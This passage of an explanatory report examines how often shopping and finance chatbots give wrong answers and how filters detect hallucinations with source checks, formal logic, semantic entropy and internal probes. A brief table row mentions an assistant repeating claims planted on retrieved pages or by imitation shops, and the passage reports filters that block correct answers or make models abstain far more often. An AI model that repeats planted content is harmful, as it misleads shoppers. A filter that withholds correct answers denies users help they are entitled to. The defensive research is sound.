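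Product.ai's price figures are closer to what the headline describes, because the study checked answers against current listed prices. Of the 913 answers it could verify, 85% matched the listed price. The other 15% were wrong, with a median error of $300. The study also gave rates of "costly errors", from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. Claude's rate was 44% on the free version and 21% on the paid one, so a customer's subscription can matter as much as the choice of company. The News International does not explain what made an error costly or what the rates are percentages of.

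Product.ai has a commercial reason to find that shoppers need product checking, but even its own figures do not support the claim that 86% of answers are wrong. According to those figures, assistants often get details wrong.

### The 57% failure rate on financial questions

Another widely reported figure, from September 2026, comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) found that popular AI models made mistakes on 57% of questions about personal finance. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots for the public's trust, and its chief executive used the results to call for regulation of AI advice.

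Saturn asked 18 models 121 British questions on subjects such as pensions, mortgages, debt and student loans, repeating each question five times. Claude Opus 5 made mistakes in 39% of its answers, the lowest rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 82%, the highest, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. The headline figure excludes one retired model. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

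Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A model can therefore get most points right and still fail often. If a question had ten required points and a model got each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 43% of the time, the same as the average pass rate in the study.

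Randall also gives the shares of several types of failure. If each failed answer belongs to one type, they convert to these shares of all answers:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |
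| Other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. An incomplete answer is not a hallucination if everything in it is true. Invented rules appeared in only about one answer in 30, but the "other" row is large and probably includes false statements such as wrong calculations.

Strict marking is easier to defend for financial advice than for most subjects, because an omission can do as much harm as a falsehood. Some models advised people in debt to pay off the highest-interest debts first. That is reasonable in general, but someone who follows it while behind on rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Claude also made up a rule that a graduate moving abroad could stop repaying a student loan. Following it could have led to higher repayments.

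Models also failed more often on harder questions. They failed 88% of the time on questions that combined several tax rules with exact figures, and 46% of the time even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. Neither Randall nor Actuarial Post reports whether the models could search the web, so the study cannot show how many errors came from bad pages and how many from memory.

### Which errors can a check against the page catch?

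Whether it helps to compare a draft with the retrieved pages depends on where the error began:

| Error | Is the statement on the retrieved page? | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a planted claim | Yes | No |
| Calling an imitation shop official | Usually | No |
| Giving an old rule as the current one | Yes | Only if it also checks dates |
| Dropping "in Scotland" from a rule | Not in that form | Yes, if it compares conditions as well as topics |
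| Quoting a price the shop never posted | No | Yes |
| Naming a regional shop that does not exist | No | Yes |
| Leaving out a deadline | Everything stated is there | Only if it looks for omissions |

Imitation shops are particularly hard for the filter to catch because they have an incentive to describe themselves as official and their goods as genuine. If the assistant repeats those claims, the shop's own page will support them. Comparing the shop's web address with a list of official ones would work better, much as a recommender can look up an item number in a catalogue. But somebody would have to keep the list up to date, recording that Russell & Bromley no longer has a website, for example, and include the small brands for which Podqi found the most risky links.

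Outdated prices are easier to correct because the assistant, or a filter that checks its output, can reopen the shop's page just before answering and copy the current price. This would not help if the shop itself were fake.

Dakota Nunley of Product.ai advises shoppers to compare several assistants or look at the manufacturer's website. The manufacturer's website is the better place to check a specification, provided shoppers find the real site. Agreement between assistants is weaker evidence, because they may all have used the same false page or copies of it.

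## How does a filter check an answer against a source?

Models add unsupported details even when they have the right document in front of them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October 2026 results from Vectara, a company that tests how faithfully models summarise documents. The latest models from four leading developers hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. A filter can still check a draft for these errors by comparing it with the document.

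### Splitting, scoring and combining

A typical filter works like this:

1. Split the draft into claims, each of which states one fact.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that is most likely to settle it.
3. Score how well the passage supports the claim, for example from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the scores into one score for the answer.
5. Compare that score with a threshold, and pass or flag the answer.

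A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) instructs the model to make each claim specific and self-contained, replace pronouns, and skip hedges and framing. A filter can't check "They must be unworn" until "they" is replaced with "the boots". The model also has to keep conditions. If it shortens "14 days, unless you bought them in the sale" to "14 days", the filter will check a statement that the chatbot never made.

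Suppose the shoe shop has corrected its support article, and the chatbot drafts this reply: "You can return the boots for a refund within 30 days. They must be unworn, and we'll refund the card you paid with." The filter might score it as follows:

| Claim | Passage in the article | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The refund period is 30 days | "within 14 days of delivery" | 0.04 |
| The boots must be unworn | "boots must be unworn" | 0.98 |
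| The refund goes to the card used | "to the original payment card" | 0.96 |

The average is 0.66, so a filter that passes any answer averaging above 0.5 would let this one through. A threshold of 0.7 would catch it, but if the reply had seven more claims that each scored 0.97, the average would rise to 0.88 and the customer would still get the wrong deadline. Using the lowest score instead of the average fixes this, because the lowest score stays at 0.04 however many true claims surround the false one. Hobbs and Hinson's system applies a similar rule within a claim, which holds only if all of its parts hold.

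The lowest-score rule causes more false alarms on long answers. If a filter wrongly flags 3% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 9% of answers with three true claims and 26% of answers with ten.

A filter can limit the damage by removing only the failing claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each claim's relevance to the retrieved documents, takes the highest score, and drops claims below a threshold set on labelled examples. However, a claim can be relevant to a document without being supported by it. For example, "The refund period is 30 days" is highly relevant to a passage that gives a refund period of 14 days.

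### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

One way to score support is to train a classifier on many pairs of passage and claim, each labelled "supported" or "unsupported". The classifier can then estimate the probability that a new passage supports a new claim. According to Hobbs and Hinson, a small classifier called MiniCheck, trained on artificial examples, matched the much larger GPT-4 at this task. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. A filter can use one to check whether a passage supports a claim.

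An LLM judge needs no special training, only instructions, the passage and the claim. It can also give reasons, which help staff review what it flags. But its verdicts are not fully repeatable. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* reran its requests to a GPT-5.4 judge, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed. The overall rates moved by four points at most, so the instability matters less for measuring a chatbot than for deciding whether to show a customer a particular answer.

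OpenAI reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 for the judge in its guide to hallucination guardrails. This means that all the accurate answers passed and made up 97% of what passed, but it does not show how many false answers the judge caught. If 97% of the test items were accurate, a filter that passed everything would get the same scores, and the guide does not give the actual share. GPT-4o also wrote the policies and conversations as well as judging the replies, so the test probably contained few of the awkward cases that real customers produce.

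### Exact checks on prices and dates

A filter can check a price or a date without estimating a probability. Software extracts "£80" from the draft, looks up the boots' price in the shop's database and compares the two numbers. The comparison gives the same result every time and never counts 30 days as a match for 14.

Companies can write other rules as code too. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model reads a policy in advance, writes a small program to check each rule, and lists when to run each one. In a retail example, the program compares the account due to receive a refund with the one the customer paid from. The model can also write a proof that the program matches a formal specification of the rule, but the proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the company meant.

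These checks depend on recognising the numbers in the first place. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, built a detector for invented figures in summaries of financial reports. It searched for patterns such as a currency sign next to a number, then looked for the same information in the source. Two people labelled the summaries in a 50-item sample, and Li and Liu scored the detector where the two agreed:

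| Kind of unsupported claim | Example | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| Magnitude without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (47%) | 2 of 53 (4%) |
| Claim that implies a number | "revenue increased" | 16 of 35 (46%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |

The detector caught nearly all of the overt errors and little more than half of the rest. Because there were only 73 cases, the true miss rate for bare magnitudes could plausibly be from about 36% to 58%. Leaving out the disputed cases probably makes the detector look more accurate than it is, because they are likely to be harder.

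But some of the misses may not matter much. The two labellers often disagreed over whether "3.3 billion" counts as a separate error when it appears inside "USD 3.3 billion". Of the 34 misses, 32 came from summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts, for which the fine-tuned models nearly always invented amounts with a currency. A filter that withholds a summary for any one error would probably have stopped many of these summaries anyway.

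Six of the seven false alarms on currency amounts were correct figures that a model had copied from real company filings. A shop's filter could similarly flag a correct answer if it isn't set up to treat "two weeks" and "14 days" as the same.

### Turning a policy into logic

Refund policies often combine several conditions, and a filter can check an answer against them by turning the whole policy into formal logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

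A language model converts the policy document into variables, such as the number of days since delivery, and rules that connect them. The company's staff can inspect and correct the rules. When the chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that applies formal logic, then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy rules.

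Suppose the shoe shop gives refunds only on unworn boots and only within 14 days. The tool would sort these drafts as follows:

| Draft | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It's been 10 days and the boots are unworn, so you can have a refund." | Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules |
| "It's been 20 days, but you can have a refund." | Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules |
| "It's been 10 days, so you can have a refund." | Satisfiable | It depends on whether the boots are unworn |

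If the three translations disagree, the tool by default reports the answer as ambiguous.

A solver can find possibilities that a language model misses. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that the money is not enough. The reply is wrong because the park sells $15 of credit for $9. Using credit reduces the senior discount from 40% to 25%, but it still lowers the total from $35.75 to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's reply.

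### What Amazon's 99% refers to

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. It made the claim at the launch, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement defines the figure. The closest match in An and colleagues' paper is a measure they call soundness:

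**soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)**

In the main test, the tool made 1,689 decisions and approved 10 wrong answers, for a soundness of 99.4%. A tool that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. This tool approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, and 42% of its decisions overall were right.

The table compares it with other methods on the same test, counting every answer that a method did not approve as flagged.

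| Method | Wrong answers flagged (recall) | Correct answers flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98% | 85% |
| The same, with one translation instead of three | 95% | 72% |
| Three LLM judges, all of which must approve | 95% | 68% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 91% | 45% |
| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% |

The tool lets through the fewest errors of these methods, but a shop that withheld every flagged answer would also withhold most of its chatbot's correct ones. An and colleagues respond that the chatbot can rewrite a flagged answer using the tool's explanation, or a member of staff can take over. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although the tool itself decided which rewritten answers were valid. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so four checks would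 keep the customer waiting 20 seconds to a minute, plus the time for rewriting.

Nobody had corrected the automatically extracted rules in that comparison. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand for several hours raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 of 44 to 20, and cut the wrong answers approved from 2 of 18 to none. One error involved a broad rule at the start of the policy, which says that passengers who miss a flight get no refund. The policy lists exceptions later, but the automatic conversion made the rule absolute, so the tool rejected a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board.

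The logic is exact, but the translation from ordinary language into logic can be wrong. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small model to do this translation. On FOLIO, a test of general reasoning, its first attempt was right 44% of the time, and the untrained small models did worse. Vague rules such as "in reasonable condition" are harder to translate than precise ones such as "within 14 days". *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that formal logic helped considerably with objective policies but only a little with subjective ones, because the model made mistakes in extracting the facts.

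The tool also ignores anything the policy's variables do not cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The tool may mark this as valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The tool only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to decide whether to block the answer.

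### Citing sources while writing

A company can also ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Amazon's shopping assistant, which receives product descriptions, customer reviews, and customers' questions and answers. The researchers, all Amazon employees, added instructions and examples to the prompt so that the model would put a numbered citation after its statements. Customers can click a citation to see the review or description behind it.

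To measure the effect, they split the answers into claims and had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judge whether the retrieved material supported each one. On real customer conversations, the share of supported claims rose from 83.9% to 95.5%. That is an increase of 11.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 13.83%. On an artificial test in which nearly all of the retrieved material was relevant, the share rose only from 96.5% to 98.7%.

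The instructions may help most when the material lacks the answer. The researchers picked 60 questions with no relevant retrieved material. With the citation prompt, every answer included a statement that information was missing. With the ordinary prompt, only 37% of answers fully matched the product facts. A model that has to name a source for each statement may be more likely to indicate when there isn't one.

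The citations were less reliable than the claims. Only 71% of citations supported their sentence, and only half of the sentences with citations had entirely correct ones. About half of all sentences had no citation. A claim can therefore have support somewhere in the retrieved material while its link leads to the wrong review. Customers may trust a sentence more because it has a link, without checking the link, so a filter should also check that the cited passage supports the claim.

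Amazon then ran a two-week trial with more than 10 million customers. Engagement with the assistant rose by 3% to 10%, depending on where in the shop it appeared. This increase does not show that the assistant's answers were more accurate.

### How accurate are the detectors?

LLM-AggreFact is a public test of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. Its main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. In November 2026, the best average on the leaderboard was about 79.5%, from Bespoke Labs' decision model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson report practically the same score for GauntletScore, which their company Genstrata developed.

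Scores vary widely across the test's 11 datasets. The leading systems scored 89% to 92% on REVEAL but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which is not far above chance. A company therefore can't assume that a filter with a good average score will work on its own support articles.

GauntletScore combines two commercial decision models with a slower general-purpose model. On their own, the two decision models each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, so a third of the unsupported claims got through. The combination scored about two points higher than either of them. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, on a sample of 2,992 claims, it was ahead by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Combining models may still save money. When both decision models confidently found a claim supported, which happened for 20% of claims, they were right 98.7% of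 the time and the system did not need the slower model. (The delivery company DoorDash also puts a cheap check before an expensive one.)

K-FinHallu, the Korean financial test, is closer to customer support because its detectors have to follow a conversation. Cho and colleagues gave each model 808 conversations, half of which ended in a hallucination. The published figures make it possible to work out how the same detectors would perform if only 10% of answers were false:

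| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 10% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84% | 11% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% | 88% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% | 91% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% | 69% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 88% | 52% | 11% |

Llama has the highest recall because it flags nearly everything. Even with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best overall, more than half of the flagged answers would be correct if false answers were that rare. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

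The detectors were worst at judging refusals. When the passages did not contain the answer and the chatbot rightly declined to give one, the commercial models often marked the refusal as an error. A filter that did this would block correct refusals. Cho and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar conversations with short explanations of the right verdict. It classified 90% of the answers and 75% of the refusals correctly, compared with 86% and 63% for GPT-5. A company with its own labelled examples may therefore not need a large model for its filter.

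A weakness of all these scores is that Cho and colleagues created the errors by having language models edit correct answers. The scores also depended on which model did the editing. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 93% of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o but only 68% of those written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which were subtler. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists naturally occurring errors as the first requirement for a good test. An and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Amazon's comparison, for which they made many of the wrong answers by deleting conditions or negating claims.

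Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of the field, notes that some detectors judge whole answers while others judge single claims or mark the exact words, and that the tests differ in where their errors come from. The share of false answers varies too. In the test in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 35% of all answers were hallucinated. Of the answers that the detector flagged, 81% really were hallucinated, which looks better than the last column of the table, but the detector missed 203 other hallucinated answers.

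### When the source is wrong or incomplete

Even a perfect detector would pass an answer that accurately repeats a wrong source, such as the shoe shop's old 30-day article. Shopping assistants face this problem constantly because sellers write the product descriptions. Zeng and colleagues mention shoes advertised as "true to size" that most customers find too large. If the filter also receives customer reviews, it can flag claims where the reviews and the description conflict, but somebody still has to decide which to believe.

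The passage needed to check a claim may also be missing. In Amazon's real conversations, only 41% of the retrieved material was relevant to the customer's question. If the shoe shop's search returns the 14-day rule without the exception for sale boots, the chatbot may tell a customer that a sale pair can be refunded, and a filter with the same passages will find that answer fully supported. A filter that runs its own search for each claim is more likely to find the exception, but it takes longer.

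A missing passage can also cause a filter to flag a true statement. If the chatbot correctly says that leather boots stretch with wear, but none of the shop's articles mention it, a strict filter will flag the sentence. The shop could require a source only for prices, dates and policies, and let general knowledge through. The filter would then have to tell the two kinds of claim apart, and it would need another way to check the general ones.

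## How can a filter detect an error when it has no source to check?

When a filter has no source to compare a draft with, it can still look for signs that the model was guessing. It can ask the model the same question again and check whether the answers agree, measure how confident the model was, or examine the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. These methods estimate how likely an answer is to be false without checking the facts.

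### Asking the same question again

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that has learned the capital of France will answer "Paris" nearly every time. If it is guessing an obscure person's birthday, it will probably give several dates.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) turned this idea into a detector that needs no documents and no access to the inside of the model. It generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes several ways to make the comparison, such as matching short runs of words, or setting questions on the text and seeing whether each version gives the same answers. Asking a language model to compare them worked best but took a lot of computing. The test covered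 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. (Kalai and colleagues' simple filter, which withholds an answer when two attempts disagree, uses the same signal.)

A comparison of wording can mistake "two weeks" and "14 days" for a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by comparing meanings. Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, a judgement they leave to GPT-3.5. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

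**semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)**

In the simpler version of the method, each p is the share of answers in one group. The full version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its words, but the two perform about equally well.

Suppose somebody asks a general assistant how long the shoe shop allows for refunds, and a filter samples five answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
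|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | "14 days", "Two weeks", "You have 14 days" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | "30 days" | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 28 days | "Four weeks" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Three of the five answers mean the same thing and the other two each mean something different, so the semantic entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five meant the same thing and 1.61 if they all meant something different. A method that compared only the wording would give 1.61 here, because all five answers are worded differently. If the company set its threshold at 0.6, the filter would flag this answer but pass one on which four of the five samples agreed (0.50).

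The grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put the full date and the year in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Long replies need more work, because a model may mention different facts each time even when its uncertainty about each one is low. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. With two questions for each of ten claims, a filter would have to generate 60 extra answers before the customer saw the reply.

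### What an AUC means

Researchers usually score these detectors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose two false answers have entropies of 1.61 and 0.50, and two correct ones have entropies of 0.95 and 0. The false answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUC is 0.75.

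Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tests, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and answered questions on general knowledge, biology and simple arithmetic.

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a company has to choose one threshold. To choose it, the company needs to know the detector's recall at a false-positive rate it can accept.

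### How confident was the model?

A filter can also use the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote. This needs only one answer, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten. But multiplying the probabilities gives long answers lower scores. If every word has a probability of 80%, a five-word answer scores 33% and a ten-word answer 11%. Detectors therefore usually average the probabilities or use the lowest one.

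Word probabilities can make a correct answer look doubtful, because the model may give the refund period a high probability but split the probability of the opening words between "You have" and "Customers can". They can also make a false answer look safe if the model has learned a common misconception, because it will give the false words a high probability.

A model's confidence can be almost the same whether its answer is right or wrong. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) measured the confidence of LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in the words of its answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. On trivia questions, its average confidence was 95.1% when it was right and 95.0% when it was wrong.

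A filter can also ask the model to check its own answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked two Llama models whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long replies. Training the models for this task made little difference. The larger model judged its own answers more accurately than the smaller one did, so newer models may do better still.

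Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 is no safer. In Ravikumar's study, models were about as confident about toys as about films, although far fewer of the toys were in the catalogue.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes each word or part of a word, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, which it uses to predict what comes next. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

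**probability of an error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)**

Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 1. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6. Adding a constant of −1.6 gives 1, which converts to a probability of 73%. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on text where they know which words are false.

Interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal numbers represent, suggests one reason this can work. Obeso and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, that found patterns linked to whether a model has information about a person or thing. These patterns also affect whether the model tries to answer or declines. But a model can recognise a name and still lack facts about it. For example, it could recognise a famous shoe brand and have to guess how long the brand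 allows for refunds.

### Catching invented names as the model writes them

Obeso and colleagues built probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. They asked models for long answers with as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels for each word or part of a word, and each detail received the highest score given to any part of it.

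They compared the probe with semantic entropy, which they adapted to long text by stopping just before each detail and sampling ten ways to continue. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The training data included no examples from the medical or mathematics tests, so the probe had learned something more general than which names are false. Its advantage was smaller on easier material. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the probe on mathematics, and a simple measure of uncertainty about the next word slightly beat the linear probe on trivia.

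The probe also takes little computation to run, because it uses numbers the model has already computed. But labelling its training data cost about $0.70 per long answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 or so in the main training set. The labels are imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

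At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct details, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented details in long factual answers, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If a reply contained 20 correct details and the probe's errors were independent, the probe would wrongly flag at least one of them 88% of the time. A company could hardly withhold every flagged reply, but it could look up the flagged details.

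The probe also doesn't target false connections between real things, such as applying the shoe shop's 28-day limit for exchanges to a refund.

### Stopping at a warning

Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to make the system abstain. For this they used a stronger version, which slightly adjusts the model as well as reading its activity and has an AUC of about 0.90 on long factual answers. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. If any part of an answer scored above 0.5, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. The published figures imply these results for Llama-3.3-70B:

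| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| With the probe | 10% | 9% | 81% |

The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, the model's net score rises from −34 to about zero, the same as a program that never answers. With some models, most of the answers the probe let through were still wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, was right on 5.5% of the questions it answered without the probe and 11.3% with it. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for real products.

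A company that rents its model over the internet usually can't read the model's internal activity. It may be able to pass the finished answer through a second, open model and read that model's activity instead. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with their stronger probes, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was applied to its own model's text.

### When the model repeats the same error

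Repeated sampling cannot detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all five samples wrongly give the refund period as 30 days, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all five were right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors. A chatbot that works from an outdated article is likely to repeat the old rule each time, so asking it again would make the answer look more reliable.

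*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each signal detects errors. It counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

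They then measured how well detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the average AUCs for four models on science and trivia questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Word probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.91 | 0.81 |
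| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance on repeated errors. By definition, a repeated error never varies, while a correct answer sometimes does and can look more suspicious. The probes lose accuracy but still catch many of these errors. They were small neural networks, so the result may not hold exactly for linear probes, which are simpler.

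A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on that model's activity and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other subject. Part of the gain may come from the second model storing more facts, since the larger models helped most in a separate comparison.

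Darshan and colleagues found the same weakness with a looser definition. They sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They labelled an error a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. When asked to name Charles Dickens's unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers. The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*.

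Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors for three of the models, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. With a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing, the shares fell to between 20% and 56% for the three models and between 7% and 20% for Dream. The exact share depends on how strict the test is, but a filter that works well with one model may miss many more errors with another.

Disagreement between the three answers detected Flickering errors with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96 and Ghosts with an AUC of 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is circular, because disagreement also defines the two groups. They therefore trained a detector on how the two diffusion models' confidence changed while generating a single answer. Ghosts were still harder to detect, but their AUC rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so changes in confidence provide some information about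 even these errors.

### How much do detectors catch at a low false-positive rate?

A chatbot answers many customer questions correctly, so a filter is useful only if it rarely flags those answers. Figures are available on how often two detectors from 2026 flag correct answers.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, aim to catch both gaps in a model's knowledge and small slips that grow over a long chain of reasoning. Their detector, HalluGuard, samples ten answers, records the model's internal activity at the end of each, and builds a table, K, of how similar these records are. It then calculates:

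**score = det(K) + log σ − log κ²**

The first term, the determinant of K, is meant to show how well the model represents the subject. The second estimates how quickly a small error can grow from one word to the next, and the third corrects for cases where tiny changes would make the calculation unstable. HalluGuard does not need to learn from examples of hallucinations.

Darshan and colleagues' full detector combines disagreement between samples with changes in confidence during writing. They tested it only on LLaDA. The table compares the two with Obeso and colleagues' linear probe:

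| Detector | Models | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 65% |
| HalluGuard | Five open models, from GPT-2 to QwQ-32B | 10% | 68% to 80% |
| HalluGuard | The same five | 5% | 57% to 70% |
| LLaDA detector | LLaDA | 30% | 66% to 88% |

HalluGuard's figures, which look the best, are hard to rely on. Another table in the same paper gives recall 6 to 10 points lower for three of the five models, on the same test at a 10% false-positive rate. Several results listed for the HaluEval test are identical to those listed elsewhere for a different test, TruthfulQA. The recall is also surprisingly high for a detector whose AUC on these tests ranges from 0.70 to 0.85. With GPT-2, for example, HalluGuard reportedly catches 75% of errors with an AUC of 0.76, while the linear probe catches 65% with an AUC of 0.87.

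A false-positive rate of 30% is too high for most customer service. If 10 of 100 answers were false, the LLaDA detector would catch about 7 to 9 of them and wrongly flag 27 correct ones. It also caught a larger share of Flickering errors than of Ghosts (92% versus 58% on trivia questions).

### Do detectors work on new subjects?

A detector that learns from examples may learn patterns specific to one subject instead of general signs of error. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) concludes that probes are mainly useful for detecting errors in the task they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe got worse on unfamiliar subjects, and that semantic entropy beat it even on familiar ones. But they had only 400 training examples per subject, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers on many subjects, which may explain why their probe worked so well when applied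 to medicine.

The length of the training answers matters too. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones lost less than 0.05 compared with probes trained on short ones. The LLaDA detector's average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 on a question set it had not been trained on.

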